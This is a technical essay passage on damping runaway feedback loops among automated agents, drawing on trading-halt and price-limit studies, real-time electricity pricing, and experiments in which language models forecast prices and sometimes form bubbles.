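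If the limit leaves the ratio of the most viral messages above 1, one would therefore expect it to delay their spread but not contain it. Groups make a ratio above 1 more likely. If a group counts as one recipient, a user who forwards a message to five groups of 100 people reaches 500, and the ratio exceeds 1 if more than one reader in 500 does the same. A limit per forwarding action also allows a determined user to forward the message again to five more recipients.

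The result comes from a simulation, not a comparison of WhatsApp before and after the change. Melo and colleagues used a model in which people go from susceptible to exposed to infected. In its standard form, infected people never stop spreading the infection, which makes delay a more likely finding than containment. Real users lose interest in old messages, so an actual limit could contain more than such a model predicts. The study is stronger evidence for limiting how many people an action reaches than for limiting how often people act.

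The exchange that Maciejewski studied contains a purer case of spacing. Its system for publishing market data sends at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. When orders arrive in a burst, the delay grows about tenfold as the system sends the backlog one packet per interval. All the messages still arrive, only later, so traders can react to every one. Strong clustering persists in this market. The limit may be too loose to matter, since reactions fade over about 22 intervals, and no data from the same market without the limit are available for comparison.

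### Errors that grow without a loop

Even an accurate measure of gain can mislead if the errors come from something other than gain. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, the paper with the misleading spectral radius mentioned earlier, groups of agents running on a small language model had to track three values through twelve updates. In a chain, each of twelve agents made one update and passed the result on. In a star, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined the proposals. In a mesh, four agents criticised each other's proposals before a majority vote.

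The study calculated the spectral radius of a matrix that adds up all direct and indirect paths of influence between agents, giving longer paths less weight. The spectral radius was 1 for the chain and 10 for both the mesh and the star, yet average cumulative error was 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the mesh, and 1,184 for the star.

The chain scores 1, the minimum for this measure, because influence runs in one direction and never returns, so there is no feedback loop. But each agent makes small mistakes, and the next agent starts from the result. Random mistakes partly cancel, so the typical error after t steps grows in proportion to √t, and the total over T steps in proportion to T^1.5. The other designs average four independent proposals, which halves the random error at each step. The chain should therefore accumulate twice as much error as they do, and the measured ratio was 1.7 to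 1.8.

A rate cap would not help the chain, because twelve updates accumulate the same error whether they take a minute or a week. Under this model, halving the number of updates would cut the cumulative error to about 35%, and having several agents make each update would also reduce it. The star and the mesh clearly did better than the chain, but the test covered only one model, one task and three designs. It shows that errors can be large even when the gain is below 1, but not how often random mistakes matter more than feedback in larger systems.

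## Cooldowns and step-size limits

A cooldown makes agents wait, and a step-size limit bounds how far one action may move a price, a quantity or some other state. Most versions of either only limit how fast a loop grows, as a rate cap does, but a few lower the gain or stop the growth. Designers often add them to a rate cap expecting them to damp the loop as well as slow it.

### Three kinds of waiting

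The simplest cooldown is a minimum wait after an agent's own action. A pricing program that must wait six hours after each change is capped at four changes a day, except that it cannot make all four within a minute, as a daily quota would allow. Like any other cap, the wait lowers the gain only if the deviation decays or triggers lapse in the meantime.

A general pause stops all agents at once when some measure, such as a price move, crosses a threshold. The agents' reaction factors don't change during the pause, so the loop resumes with the same gain. The result depends on how much of the deviation remains when the loop resumes. If none remains, the loop has nothing to amplify until the next disturbance, and if all of it remains, the loop continues from where it stopped. Suppose a loop with a gain of 1.25 runs one round a minute, and trading pauses for five minutes whenever the price is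 more than 5% from its resting value. If outside traders halve the deviation during each pause, a price that stopped at just over 5% restarts at about 2.5% and passes 5% again on the fourth round. The deviation never exceeds 6.25%, but the market is closed for more than half of the time.

As with a rate cap, a general pause works best if it exempts the correcting agents. Exchanges come close to this by accepting new orders during a pause without executing them. Programs that react to trades then have nothing to react to, while anyone who thinks the price is wrong can still offer to buy or sell.

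Some programs ignore whatever arrives while they wait. If the loop consists of messages or other events, this lowers the gain directly. Suppose each message would trigger 1.25 replies across a large group, and every agent that has just replied ignores new messages for a time c. If messages reach an agent at random at a rate ν, it ignores νc of them on average after each reply. It therefore answers one message in every 1 + νc, and the branching ratio falls to

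1.25 / (1 + νc)

The ratio is below 1 if νc exceeds 0.25. As traffic falls, fewer messages arrive during the waits and the ratio rises towards 1.25, so traffic settles where the ratio is 1. With a wait of one hour, each agent then receives a message every four hours and sends one every five. If the agents queued messages instead of ignoring them, traffic would rise until each agent sent one an hour. Ignoring messages can therefore hold a loop well below the cap, but it does not reliably end the loop.

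When two agents are answering each other, ignoring messages during a cooldown ends the exchange if the reply arrives before the cooldown is over. On Moltbook, 98% of first replies came within five minutes, so a rule that made agents ignore replies for five minutes after posting would cut off nearly all such exchanges, including useful ones. For this to work, the agents could never go back to the ignored messages. If they had a scheduled check for unread messages, like the one Flux set up in the nine-day relay, the rule would only delay their replies.

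Netting combines everything that arrives during the wait into one response. In a loop of messages, ten messages then get one reply, which lowers the branching ratio. In a price loop, the gain usually stays the same. An agent that moves its price by half of each change it sees would raise it by 2.5 in total, whether it responded to rises of 2, 2 and 1 separately or to the net rise of 5. Netting removes reactions to noise because moves that cancel lead to no response, but the moves in a reinforcing loop go in one direction and do not cancel.

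Netting price moves can raise the gain. An agent that ignores moves below 1% and responds to larger ones with moves twice as large will ignore two separate rises of 0.6%, but it will respond to a net rise of 1.2% with a rise of 2.4%.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Financial markets have the longest record of general pauses. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the E-mini futures contract lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, and the recovery began right after a five-second halt. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from a joint report on the events by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

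According to the joint report, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This limited its rate of selling, but the limit rose as others traded more. If each contract it sold had generated more than eleven contracts of trading, including resales among other programs, its sales would have accelerated by themselves. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

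An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading. It takes effect when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders turn into sales once the price has fallen to a set level, so a fall can trigger sales that push the price down further. In Senate testimony for CME, Duffy (2010) described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, just before the halt. Trading reopened at 1,056.75 points, and the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

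During the five seconds, traders could place, change and cancel orders but could not trade, so no new price could set off further stop orders. The halt also gave buyers time to enter orders, which Duffy says was its purpose, and an auction then matched the accumulated orders at a single price. The market probably needed new buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues find that the intermediaries who trade in and out within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, less than a twelfth of the planned sale. Faster trading among these firms could not have absorbed the sale.

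The joint report and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that the halt helped cause the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, leave this open. They found that trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, appeared in the public data feed with a growing delay from about the time the crash began. Traders who relied on that feed saw outdated prices and may have withdrawn as a result. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the late trades as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The labelling began shortly after the halt, so either could have started the recovery, or the halt could have been necessary but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues call these observations preliminary.

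The halt covered only the futures contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities occurred at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture shares fell from $39.98 to one cent between 2:46 and 2:49, after the E-mini had reopened.

Pausing everyone therefore requires authority over every part of the loop. An organisation has that authority over its own agents, and the members of a shared environment can agree in advance on when to pause. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has that authority on the open internet.

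Five seconds may also be too short for some disturbances. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a joint advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the halt had worked well, but its members warned that it might not be enough if major news caused the price move.

### Pauses in individual stocks

We cannot tell from a single halt what would have happened without it, but pauses in individual stocks are common enough to allow comparisons. Starting in June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved too far within five minutes.

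Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied 195 such pauses on Nasdaq up to June 2014. They compared the change in volatility around these pauses with the change around 1,755 earlier moves of more than 5% in five minutes, in the same stocks and the same direction, from the 17 months before the rule existed.

Volatility was already higher in the half hour before a trading pause than before a comparable price move without the pause rule. After the pause it was about twice as high as in the comparison group and stayed high for about 30 minutes. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened. But the pauses tended to break price trends. Traders used them to place orders against the direction of the move, and prices calculated from the waiting orders were good predictors of the price at which trading would resume.

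For a reinforcing loop, the broken trend matters more than the extra volatility, because a runaway price is a trend. The result is less encouraging for an overshooting loop, because a pause should reduce price swings and they were larger afterward. Hautsch and Horvath also find that the waiting orders converged on a new price soon after a pause began. They conclude that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts, which makes it more plausible that five seconds were enough for the E-mini.

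Newer evidence from Japan suggests the opposite about volatility. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, examined the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. Tokyo sets the pause threshold as a fixed number of yen for each price range. If the threshold is 30 yen, a stock at 1,000 yen pauses after a 3% move and one at 1,500 yen after a 2% move. The same news can therefore pause one stock and not the other, for reasons unrelated to either stock's volatility. Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to isolate the effect of the pause.

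The study found lower volatility and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices after pauses. The order records show that traders offered to trade against the initial move at prices attractive enough to push it back. The benefit was weaker for highly volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling. Outside buyers are least willing to step in at such times, when their buying is most needed to stop a selling loop.

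The two studies measure partly different things. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that does not, so their result includes any change in behaviour caused by expecting a pause. Kasahara and Yamada compare stocks in a market where everyone already expects pauses. A rule could therefore make trading more volatile in general even if each pause calms it. This difference cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Hautsch and Horvath also find high volatility after the pause. Kasahara and Yamada suspect that other changes between the two periods, such as more high-frequency trading, affected the Nasdaq result. The pauses they studied also differ from Nasdaq's, since most occurred at the morning opening and could end as soon as enough opposing orders arrived.

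### Trading ahead of a halt

The threshold that triggers a cooldown can change a feedback loop's gain before the loop reaches it. The US stock market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, halts again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how investors behave as such a halt approaches.

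In one model of trading halts, investors who still hold shares when the market halts cannot sell them if bad news follows, so some sell beforehand. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives the remaining holders more reason to sell. Economists call this pull towards the threshold the magnet effect.

Fear of a trading halt can create a runaway loop in a market that would otherwise settle. Suppose the market's deviation from its starting price is normally multiplied by a gain of 0.9 at each step, but fear of a halt at 7% raises the gain to 1.15 once the market is down 5%. A fall of 4% still fades, but a fall of 5.5% grows to 6.3% and then to 7.3%, which triggers the halt.

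Chen and colleagues compared the model with E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicts, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely when the market neared a threshold. Volatility tends to rise in falling markets even without a threshold, so this pattern supports the model but does not prove it. In the model, halts help investors overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and harm them if most of it serves to share risk.

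In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a threshold of 5%. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and regulators soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and added to volatility. Limits can also reinforce each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that reached their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

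Hui Chen argues in an interview with Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that circuit breaker thresholds should be wider in markets where prices normally move more. He also recommends looking for direct signs of disorderly trading, because the price level alone does not show whether a feedback loop or real news caused a fall. In March 2020, the US breaker halted trading four times in ten days, although Chen found no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market beforehand.

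These studies concern human traders and programs under human direction. An AI agent that knows the threshold and cannot act during the halt would have the same reason to act early. An operator could therefore weaken the magnet effect by keeping the threshold secret, at least until agents learn it from repeated halts.

### Four kinds of step-size limit

Like a rate cap, a step-size limit does not reduce the gain near the resting point, even though it does not depend on time. Small deviations lead to steps too small for the limit to restrict. Suppose a price has a resting value of 100, a gain of 1.25 and a limit of 5% per change. At 101, the loop adds 0.25 in the next round, far less than the limit allows. The deviation keeps growing by 25% per round until the price reaches 125, some 15 rounds later, when the limit first restricts the loop.

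Once the limit restricts the steps, the result depends on how the limit is defined. The table shows a price that starts at 100, with agents whose rules would raise it by 25% each round.

| Round | No limit | At most 5% per round | At most 5 units per round | Ceiling of 120 | At most 5% above the average of the last five prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 105 | 105 | 120 | 105 |
| 10 | 931 | 163 | 150 | 120 | 120 |
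| 20 | 8,674 | 265 | 200 | 120 | 142 |
| 40 | 752,316 | 704 | 300 | 120 | 197 |

A percentage limit slows the growth but leaves it exponential. At 5% a round, the price doubles in about 14 rounds, compared with three without the limit. If bordeebook's software had raised its price by at most 5% a day, the price would have taken 248 days to climb from $134.97 back to its peak, instead of 51.

A fixed-amount limit makes the growth linear. With a limit of $10 per change and one change a day, the same climb would have taken about 6,500 years. The amount is hard to choose because $10 is more than a quarter of the price of a used copy at $35.54 but makes no practical difference to a book that already costs a million dollars.

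The Tokyo Stock Exchange uses a linear limit when it pauses trading in a stock. Every three minutes, it widens the permitted price range by a fixed number of yen, until a price inside the range matches buyers with sellers. On 13 March 2020, buy and sell orders for Toyota shares balanced at 5,850 yen at the 9:00 opening, well below the range. The exchange widened the range three times while new orders raised the balancing price, and trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen. The exchange sets the number of yen according to the stock's last price, usually at between 1.5% and 3% of that price. The limit is therefore linear within a single pause but behaves like a percentage limit over a long rise.

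Of these limits, only a ceiling around a fixed reference stops the growth, though it does not lower the gain. A $200 ceiling would have stopped the growth in bordeebook's price. The ceiling is less effective if the reference moves. The 20% threshold for US stocks is measured each day from the previous day's close, so if the market fell to that threshold on five days in a row, it would lose about 67%.

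A fixed reference also holds back a price that should move, for example because costs have doubled. Evidence on daily price limits in Tokyo is mixed. Kasahara and Yamada cite one study that found the limits cause volatility to spill over and another that found they curb temporary volatility.

### Overshooting loops and limited corrections

A step-size limit helps more in an overshooting loop, because the agents move in the right direction and the limit keeps them from going much too far. With a gain of −1.25 and no limit, a deviation of 103 would swing to −129. With a limit of 10 units per step, it falls by 10 a round to 3. The loop then overshoots to −3.75, 4.69 and −5.31, and from there it alternates between 4.69 and −5.31. The resting point is still unstable, but these swings can never exceed 5.6 units in either direction. A smaller limit narrows the swings further but makes the agents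 take longer to correct a large disturbance.

A step-size limit can do harm if it applies to agents that hold back a reinforcing loop. Suppose a deviation grows by 5% a round and correcting agents may remove at most 10 units a round. They can shrink a deviation of less than 200 units, but a larger one grows by more than 10 units a round and keeps growing despite their corrections. Aircraft that need constant correction to stay stable face a similar danger because their actuators are limited. An operator can avoid this problem by limiting only steps away from a reference value, but this requires a reference that the operator trusts.

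### A band that follows the price

The last column of the table shows a band whose reference is an average of recent prices. At first, the price grows more slowly under this band than under the other two limits that permit growth. But each rise also raises the average, which raises the next permitted price. In the long run, the price grows by about 1.6% a round, so it doubles every 42 rounds and overtakes the price under the fixed-amount limit after about 116.

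Starting in 2013, the US Limit Up-Limit Down rule replaced the earlier single-stock pauses. It prohibits trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. For most large stocks, the limit is 5%. If trading cannot continue within these limits, the exchanges pause the stock for five minutes.

The speed that such a band allows follows from the delay in the average. If a price rises steadily, with total growth u (measured as a natural logarithm) over five minutes, the ratio of the current price to its five-minute average is

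u / (1 − e^(−u))

The ratio reaches 1.05 at u = 0.098, or just under 2% a minute. A price that climbs slightly more slowly never touches the band if trades are evenly spread and the average updates continuously, yet it doubles in about 35 minutes and more than triples within an hour. The band therefore stops jumps but not a loop that moves the price at a moderate, constant pace.

The rule's hardest test came on 24 August 2015. A sell-off in Asian shares had spread to other markets, and many US stocks opened late or in disorder. Exchange-traded funds, which trade like stocks but represent a basket of other securities, fell sharply. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 trading halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. That is more than three halts per affected product, while 80% of such products had none.

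Repeated halts are to be expected if the band moves to wherever trading resumes. At the time, the bands were twice as wide during the first fifteen minutes of trading, which made them 10% for most large stocks. With a 10% band, a security that falls to the lower edge three times, restarting each time from where it stopped, loses 27%. Some of the halts on 24 August came while prices were rising again, so the number of halts does not measure how far any product fell.

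The halts had more than one cause. Safeguards against sharp sell-offs had kept nearly half of the securities that the funds held from trading at the New York Stock Exchange opening, which made the funds hard to value. But a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung violently, although all Nasdaq stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a surge in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of offers to trade. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt, and funds with normally high turnover were less likely to.

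The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, counted more than 1,300 halts and noted that the exchanges had no common procedure for reopening after a halt, which it said may have added to the volatility. To address this, NYSE proposed longer halts for securities whose buy and sell orders were still out of balance, and more room for the reopening price to move. It also dropped stop orders, which removes one cause of self-reinforcing price falls. A later amendment to the plan introduced consistent bands across exchanges after a pause, which should reduce repeated pauses in the same security, according to Markets Media.

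The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the rule permanent and ended the doubling of the bands at the opening. In a 2026 filing with the SEC, the exchanges proposed to extend the rule to overnight trading in two phases. They believe the rule has reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades, which could be true even though the band does not prevent a steady climb.

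### Step size times rate

A step-size limit needs a rate cap, because an agent that may raise a price by 5% as often as it likes can raise it by any amount. A rate cap needs a step-size limit for the opposite reason, since agents may respond to a cap with larger actions. Together the two determine a maximum speed. With at most N changes a day and a limit of s per change, the price can rise in a day by

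(1 + s)^N − 1

| Limit per change | Changes per day | Largest rise in a day | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 14.2 days |
| 5% | 4 | 21.6% | 3.6 days |
| 5% | 24 | 223% | 14 hours |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1% | 17.4 days |
| 1% | 24 | 27.0% | 2.9 days |

A limit of 5% per change, with four changes a day, permits a rise of 21.6% a day and about 350-fold growth in a month. A limit of 1% an hour permits even more. To allow at most 5% a day with four changes, an operator has to set the limit at about 1.2% per change. No combination in the table lets the loop settle, because they all limit how fast the price can move without changing how the agents react to it.

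The calculation also applies only when a single agent sets the price. Ten agents, each limited to four 5% increases a day, could raise a shared price sevenfold in a day. A limit on the price itself avoids this problem. Limit Up-Limit Down applies the same band to a stock regardless of how many programs trade it.

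## Damping the reaction to other agents

Rate caps, cooldowns and most step-size limits don't change the rules agents use to react to each other. Damping can mean either of two changes to those rules. Under partial adjustment, an agent moves only part of the way to its intended value. Under discounting, the intended value itself depends less on what other agents do. Of the two, only discounting can stop a price spiral.

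### Moving part of the way

Suppose that an agent's value deviates from its resting point by x and that its rule prescribes a deviation of g · x. If the agent moves only a fraction α of the way there, it ends up at (1 − α) · x + α · g · x. One round therefore multiplies the deviation by

1 + α(g − 1)

The new gain equals the original gain g at α = 1 and moves linearly towards 1 as α shrinks. An overshooting loop has an original gain below −1, so reducing α brings the gain into the stable range between −1 and 1. With g = −1.5, the new gain is 1 − 2.5α, and the loop settles if α is below 0.8. At α = 0.4 the new gain is zero, so a single round removes the whole deviation.

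In a reinforcing loop with g above 1, lowering α brings the effective gain closer to 1 but never below it. With g = 1.25 and α = 0.2, the deviation still grows by 5% a round. In such a loop, partial adjustment, like a rate cap, slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

A group of agents can have several patterns of deviation at once, and the same α applies to all of them. Akrout (2026), in *Stabilizing Vector Approximate Message Passing with Circuit-Designed Lag-Lead Damping*, studies this problem in an algorithm that recovers a signal from noisy measurements. Two modules pass an estimate back and forth, and on difficult problems each overcorrects the other. In one instance the worst pattern grew by more than 17% a round, and it faded only if α was below about 0.85. But a smaller α also slows the decay of patterns that were already fading, because it pulls their gains towards 1 too. The best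 value, 0.54, still left a spectral radius of 0.92, so the slowest pattern lost only 8% a round. Akrout did somewhat better by adding a small term that opposes the estimate's latest change and acts mainly on fast swings.

### Giving other agents less weight

A discounting agent mixes its usual response with a fixed reference value, the anchor. The anchor has weight w and the response has weight 1 − w. If the anchor lies at the loop's resting point, the gain becomes

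(1 − w) · g

A large enough w therefore stabilizes either kind of loop. The table compares the two kinds of damping. Its first column gives the weight an agent keeps on its own old value (1 − α, under partial adjustment) or puts on the anchor (w, under discounting).

| Weight | g = 1.25, partial adjustment | g = 1.25, discounting | g = −1.5, partial adjustment | g = −1.5, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
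| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.00 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Partial adjustment needs less weight than an anchor to settle the overshooting loop, and it doesn't move the resting point, as a misplaced anchor would. In the reinforcing loop, an agent's own old value is a poor reference because the loop has already pushed it up.

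The two booksellers' loop had a gain of 1.268, so it would have settled if w had exceeded 1 − 1/1.268, or about 0.21. Either seller could have done this alone, because reducing either factor reduces the gain. If both had discounted, a weight of about 0.11 each would have been enough.

Stability did not require the anchor to be a good estimate of the book's value, but the final price depends on it. With an anchor P, the loop's resting point is no longer zero, and the discounting seller's price settles at

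w · P / (1 − (1 − w) · g)

| Weight on the anchor | Gain | Final price, as a multiple of the anchor | Rounds to halve the distance to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.01 | none, the price diverges | none |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 5.1 | 14 |
| 0.30 | 0.89 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.5 |

At w = 0.3, an anchor at the book's original price of $32.95 would have led to a price of about $88, which is high for a used textbook, but somebody might pay it. The ratio of the price to the anchor falls as w rises, so an operator who wants prices near the anchor needs a weight well above the minimum.

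### Reactions that discounting does not reach

Discounting other agents does not change how an agent reacts to itself. In the earlier two-agent example, with a factor of 0.6 for an agent's own last deviation and 0.5 for the other's, deviations die out only if w exceeds 0.2 when both agents discount each other, or 0.36 when only one does. If the factor for an agent's own deviation were above 1, the agents would diverge even if they ignored each other completely.

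In the model of Xie and colleagues, two agents that read each other's output would have to become about fifteen times less likely to believe each other before a false claim stopped spreading. At that point, they would have little reason to communicate. The reduction would not need to be as large if the agents were better at dropping false claims.

### Electricity prices

In real-time electricity pricing, the gain has a familiar economic meaning. Consumers pay a price that follows the wholesale market, which in much of the United States changes every five minutes. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, model a market whose operator cannot see how consumers will respond. The operator assumes that demand will be the same as in the previous interval and charges the cost of supplying the last unit. A high price cuts demand, the low demand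 produces a low price, and demand then rebounds, so the loop overshoots.

The strength of each reaction is a price elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 2% and raises supply by 1%, then when the price is 1% too high, demand is 2% too low, and the next price has to be 2% too low for supply to match, so the gain is −2. In general, the size of the gain is the elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of supply, a ratio that Roozbehani and colleagues call the relative price elasticity.

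They prove that the market is stable if θ, the largest value of this ratio across all prices, is below 1. Volatility is then at most C / (1 − θ), where C depends on the size of the disturbances. The length of the pricing interval does not appear in the condition, so in this model a longer interval would not stabilize the market.

Consumers on a fixed tariff act like an anchor. If a share w of all demand ignores the price, the gain in the example goes from −2 to −2(1 − w), and the market settles if w is above one half. One of the paper's examples adds a fixed block of demand to these elasticities, and in simulations it loses stability when the block is smaller than 0.25 in the model's units, which is exactly half of the demand at the resting point. With a block of 0.3 the market is stable, although θ is still 2 because the block makes little difference at very low prices, where responsive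 demand is very large. Roozbehani and colleagues prove stability in that case with a refined version of the ratio. A ratio below 1 is therefore sufficient for stability but not always necessary.

They also simulated a day of five-minute prices in two markets where the responsive demand alone would have a gain of −2. Prices were about 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing when 7.5% of the normal fixed demand was left, and 2.3 times as volatile when 70% was left. They expect batteries and automatic demand response to make demand more elastic, which would push real grids towards the unstable range.

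The operator could also smooth its forecast by combining demand from several past intervals, which resembles partial adjustment. In simulations, this could settle small disturbances at ratios up to about 3, but once the ratio exceeded 1.05 it did not settle the market from every starting point. A tariff that passed on only 40% of each price deviation would be a form of discounting, and would reduce a gain of −2 to −0.8 without requiring any action from consumers.

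### Language models as forecasters

Nobody writes down an elasticity for a language model, so its reaction has to be measured. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a laboratory experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of the human participants. Six agents forecast a price for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they are. The average forecast, F, then determines the price, apart from a little noise:

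- In the reinforcing market, the price is 20/21 · (F + 3), so a higher forecast raises it.
- In the opposing market, the price is 20/21 · (123 − F), so a higher forecast lowers it.

Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60, and the instructions stated which kind of market the agents were in. If every agent used the last price as its forecast, the gain would be 0.952 in one market and −0.952 in the other, and a deviation would take 14 rounds to halve in either.

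To compare the agents with people, the researchers fitted a single rule to each forecaster:

forecast = u · (last price) + v · (own last forecast) + (1 − u − v) · 60 + c · (last price change)

The rule contains both kinds of damping. The weight v on the agent's own last forecast is partial adjustment, and the remaining weight on 60 is discounting. The factor c measures trend-following, which works against both.

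If an agent splits its weight equally between the last price and its own last forecast, each round in the opposing market multiplies the deviation by 0.5 − 0.476 = 0.024, removing almost all of it. In the reinforcing market, the factor is 0.5 + 0.476 = 0.976, so halving a deviation takes 29 rounds instead of 14. If the agent put half its weight on 60 instead of its own last forecast, the factor would have a magnitude of 0.476 in both markets.

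In the opposing market, people settled within about ten rounds, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25, with swings that sometimes widened before they shrank. In the reinforcing market, GPT-4 quickly reached a steady price slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 drifted far from it and did not converge. The trend factor c was close to zero in the opposing market for people and both models. In the reinforcing market, it averaged 0.67 for people, about the same for GPT-4 and more for GPT-3.5. The agents therefore followed trends in the reinforcing market, where doing so is destabilizing.

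One of the GPT-3.5 price rises ended by accident. In round 39 an agent forecast a price 2.5 lower than before, although it still wrote that the price would rise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to randomness in the model's output. The other agents' forecasts then levelled off and eventually followed the price down.

GPT-4's stability also depended on how many of their own past answers the agents could see. When they saw only the latest one, they failed to converge in either market, although they still saw every past price. They converged when they could see their last three answers.

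### Bubbles in fifteen models

A larger study tested newer models in a market that is harder to stabilize. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran 15 language models in an experiment first done with people in 2008. Six agents again forecast for 50 rounds. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per round on average and cash earns 5%, so its fundamental price is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The market price is

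(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The agents did not know this equation, but they knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work out the 60. In the study, a bubble is a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. The first runs used six copies of the same model.

| Forecasters | Runs | Share of runs with a bubble | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds for the price to halve after the peak |
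|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Ten other models | 6 to 20 each | 0% | none | none |

Among the ten models without bubbles, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at or very near 60. With the other seven, the price wandered or settled at a slightly wrong level. Every agent in these markets acted once per round, so the results differed because of how the models reacted, not how often.

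The models that formed bubbles tended to be of middling ability. Weaker models did not extrapolate strongly enough, and the strongest worked out the fundamental price. Saxena and colleagues also varied the reaction of a single model, Qwen3-14B, which produced no bubbles in 40 runs with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When they kept the reasoning off but prompted it to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. A line in a prompt can therefore move a loop across the threshold. These tests strengthened the reaction, and we do not yet know whether a prompt to use an anchor would weaken it as reliably.

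Some models may have behaved well partly because they recalled the original experiment. Several of the strongest could name it from its instructions, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which nobody had given it. But o3 also recognised the experiment, and it still formed a bubble every time.

### How many forecasters need an anchor

The agents in this market have to forecast two rounds beyond the last price they know, which makes trend-following more dangerous than in the 2025 experiment. Suppose that each agent's forecast is the last known price plus c times the last price change. If x_t is the deviation from 60 in round t, the price equation gives

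x_t = ((1 + c) · x_(t−1) − c · x_(t−2)) / 1.05

Such an equation has two growth factors, and their product is c / 1.05. The market diverges if c is above 1.05, because at least one factor then exceeds 1 in size, and settles if c is below 1.05, because both are then smaller than 1. An agent that extends the last change in a straight line has to add it twice, once for each round, so its c is 2. That is far above the threshold, and in a market of such agents the deviation eventually grows by about 80% a round. At that pace, an overpricing of 10 would reach the experiment's upper limit on prices in about eight rounds, close to what most of the bubble-forming models produced.

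If some of the six agents always forecast 60, they dilute the others' reaction.

| Agents that always forecast 60 | Growth factor per round (others at c = 2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | runaway price |
| 1 | 1.26 | widening swings |
| 2 | 1.13 | widening swings |
| 3 | 0.98 | swings that fade slowly |
| 4 | 0.80 | swings that fade quickly |

Three of the six agents must hold the anchor to stabilize the market, and even then the swings are about 30% of their original size after 50 rounds. One bookseller could stabilize a loop alone because all of the influence passed through each seller. In a market that averages everyone's forecasts, one agent in six holding the anchor removes only a sixth of the reaction.

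### Mixed markets

By this reckoning, a market with two trend-followers and four steady forecasters should settle, but bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs when Saxena and colleagues tested a similar mix. They used one agent each from Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, of which only the first two had formed bubbles by themselves. Prices stayed calm in 30% of runs and were volatile without a bubble in the remaining 18%. In 12% of runs, the price was fairly calm for the first half (25 rounds) and a bubble formed afterwards.

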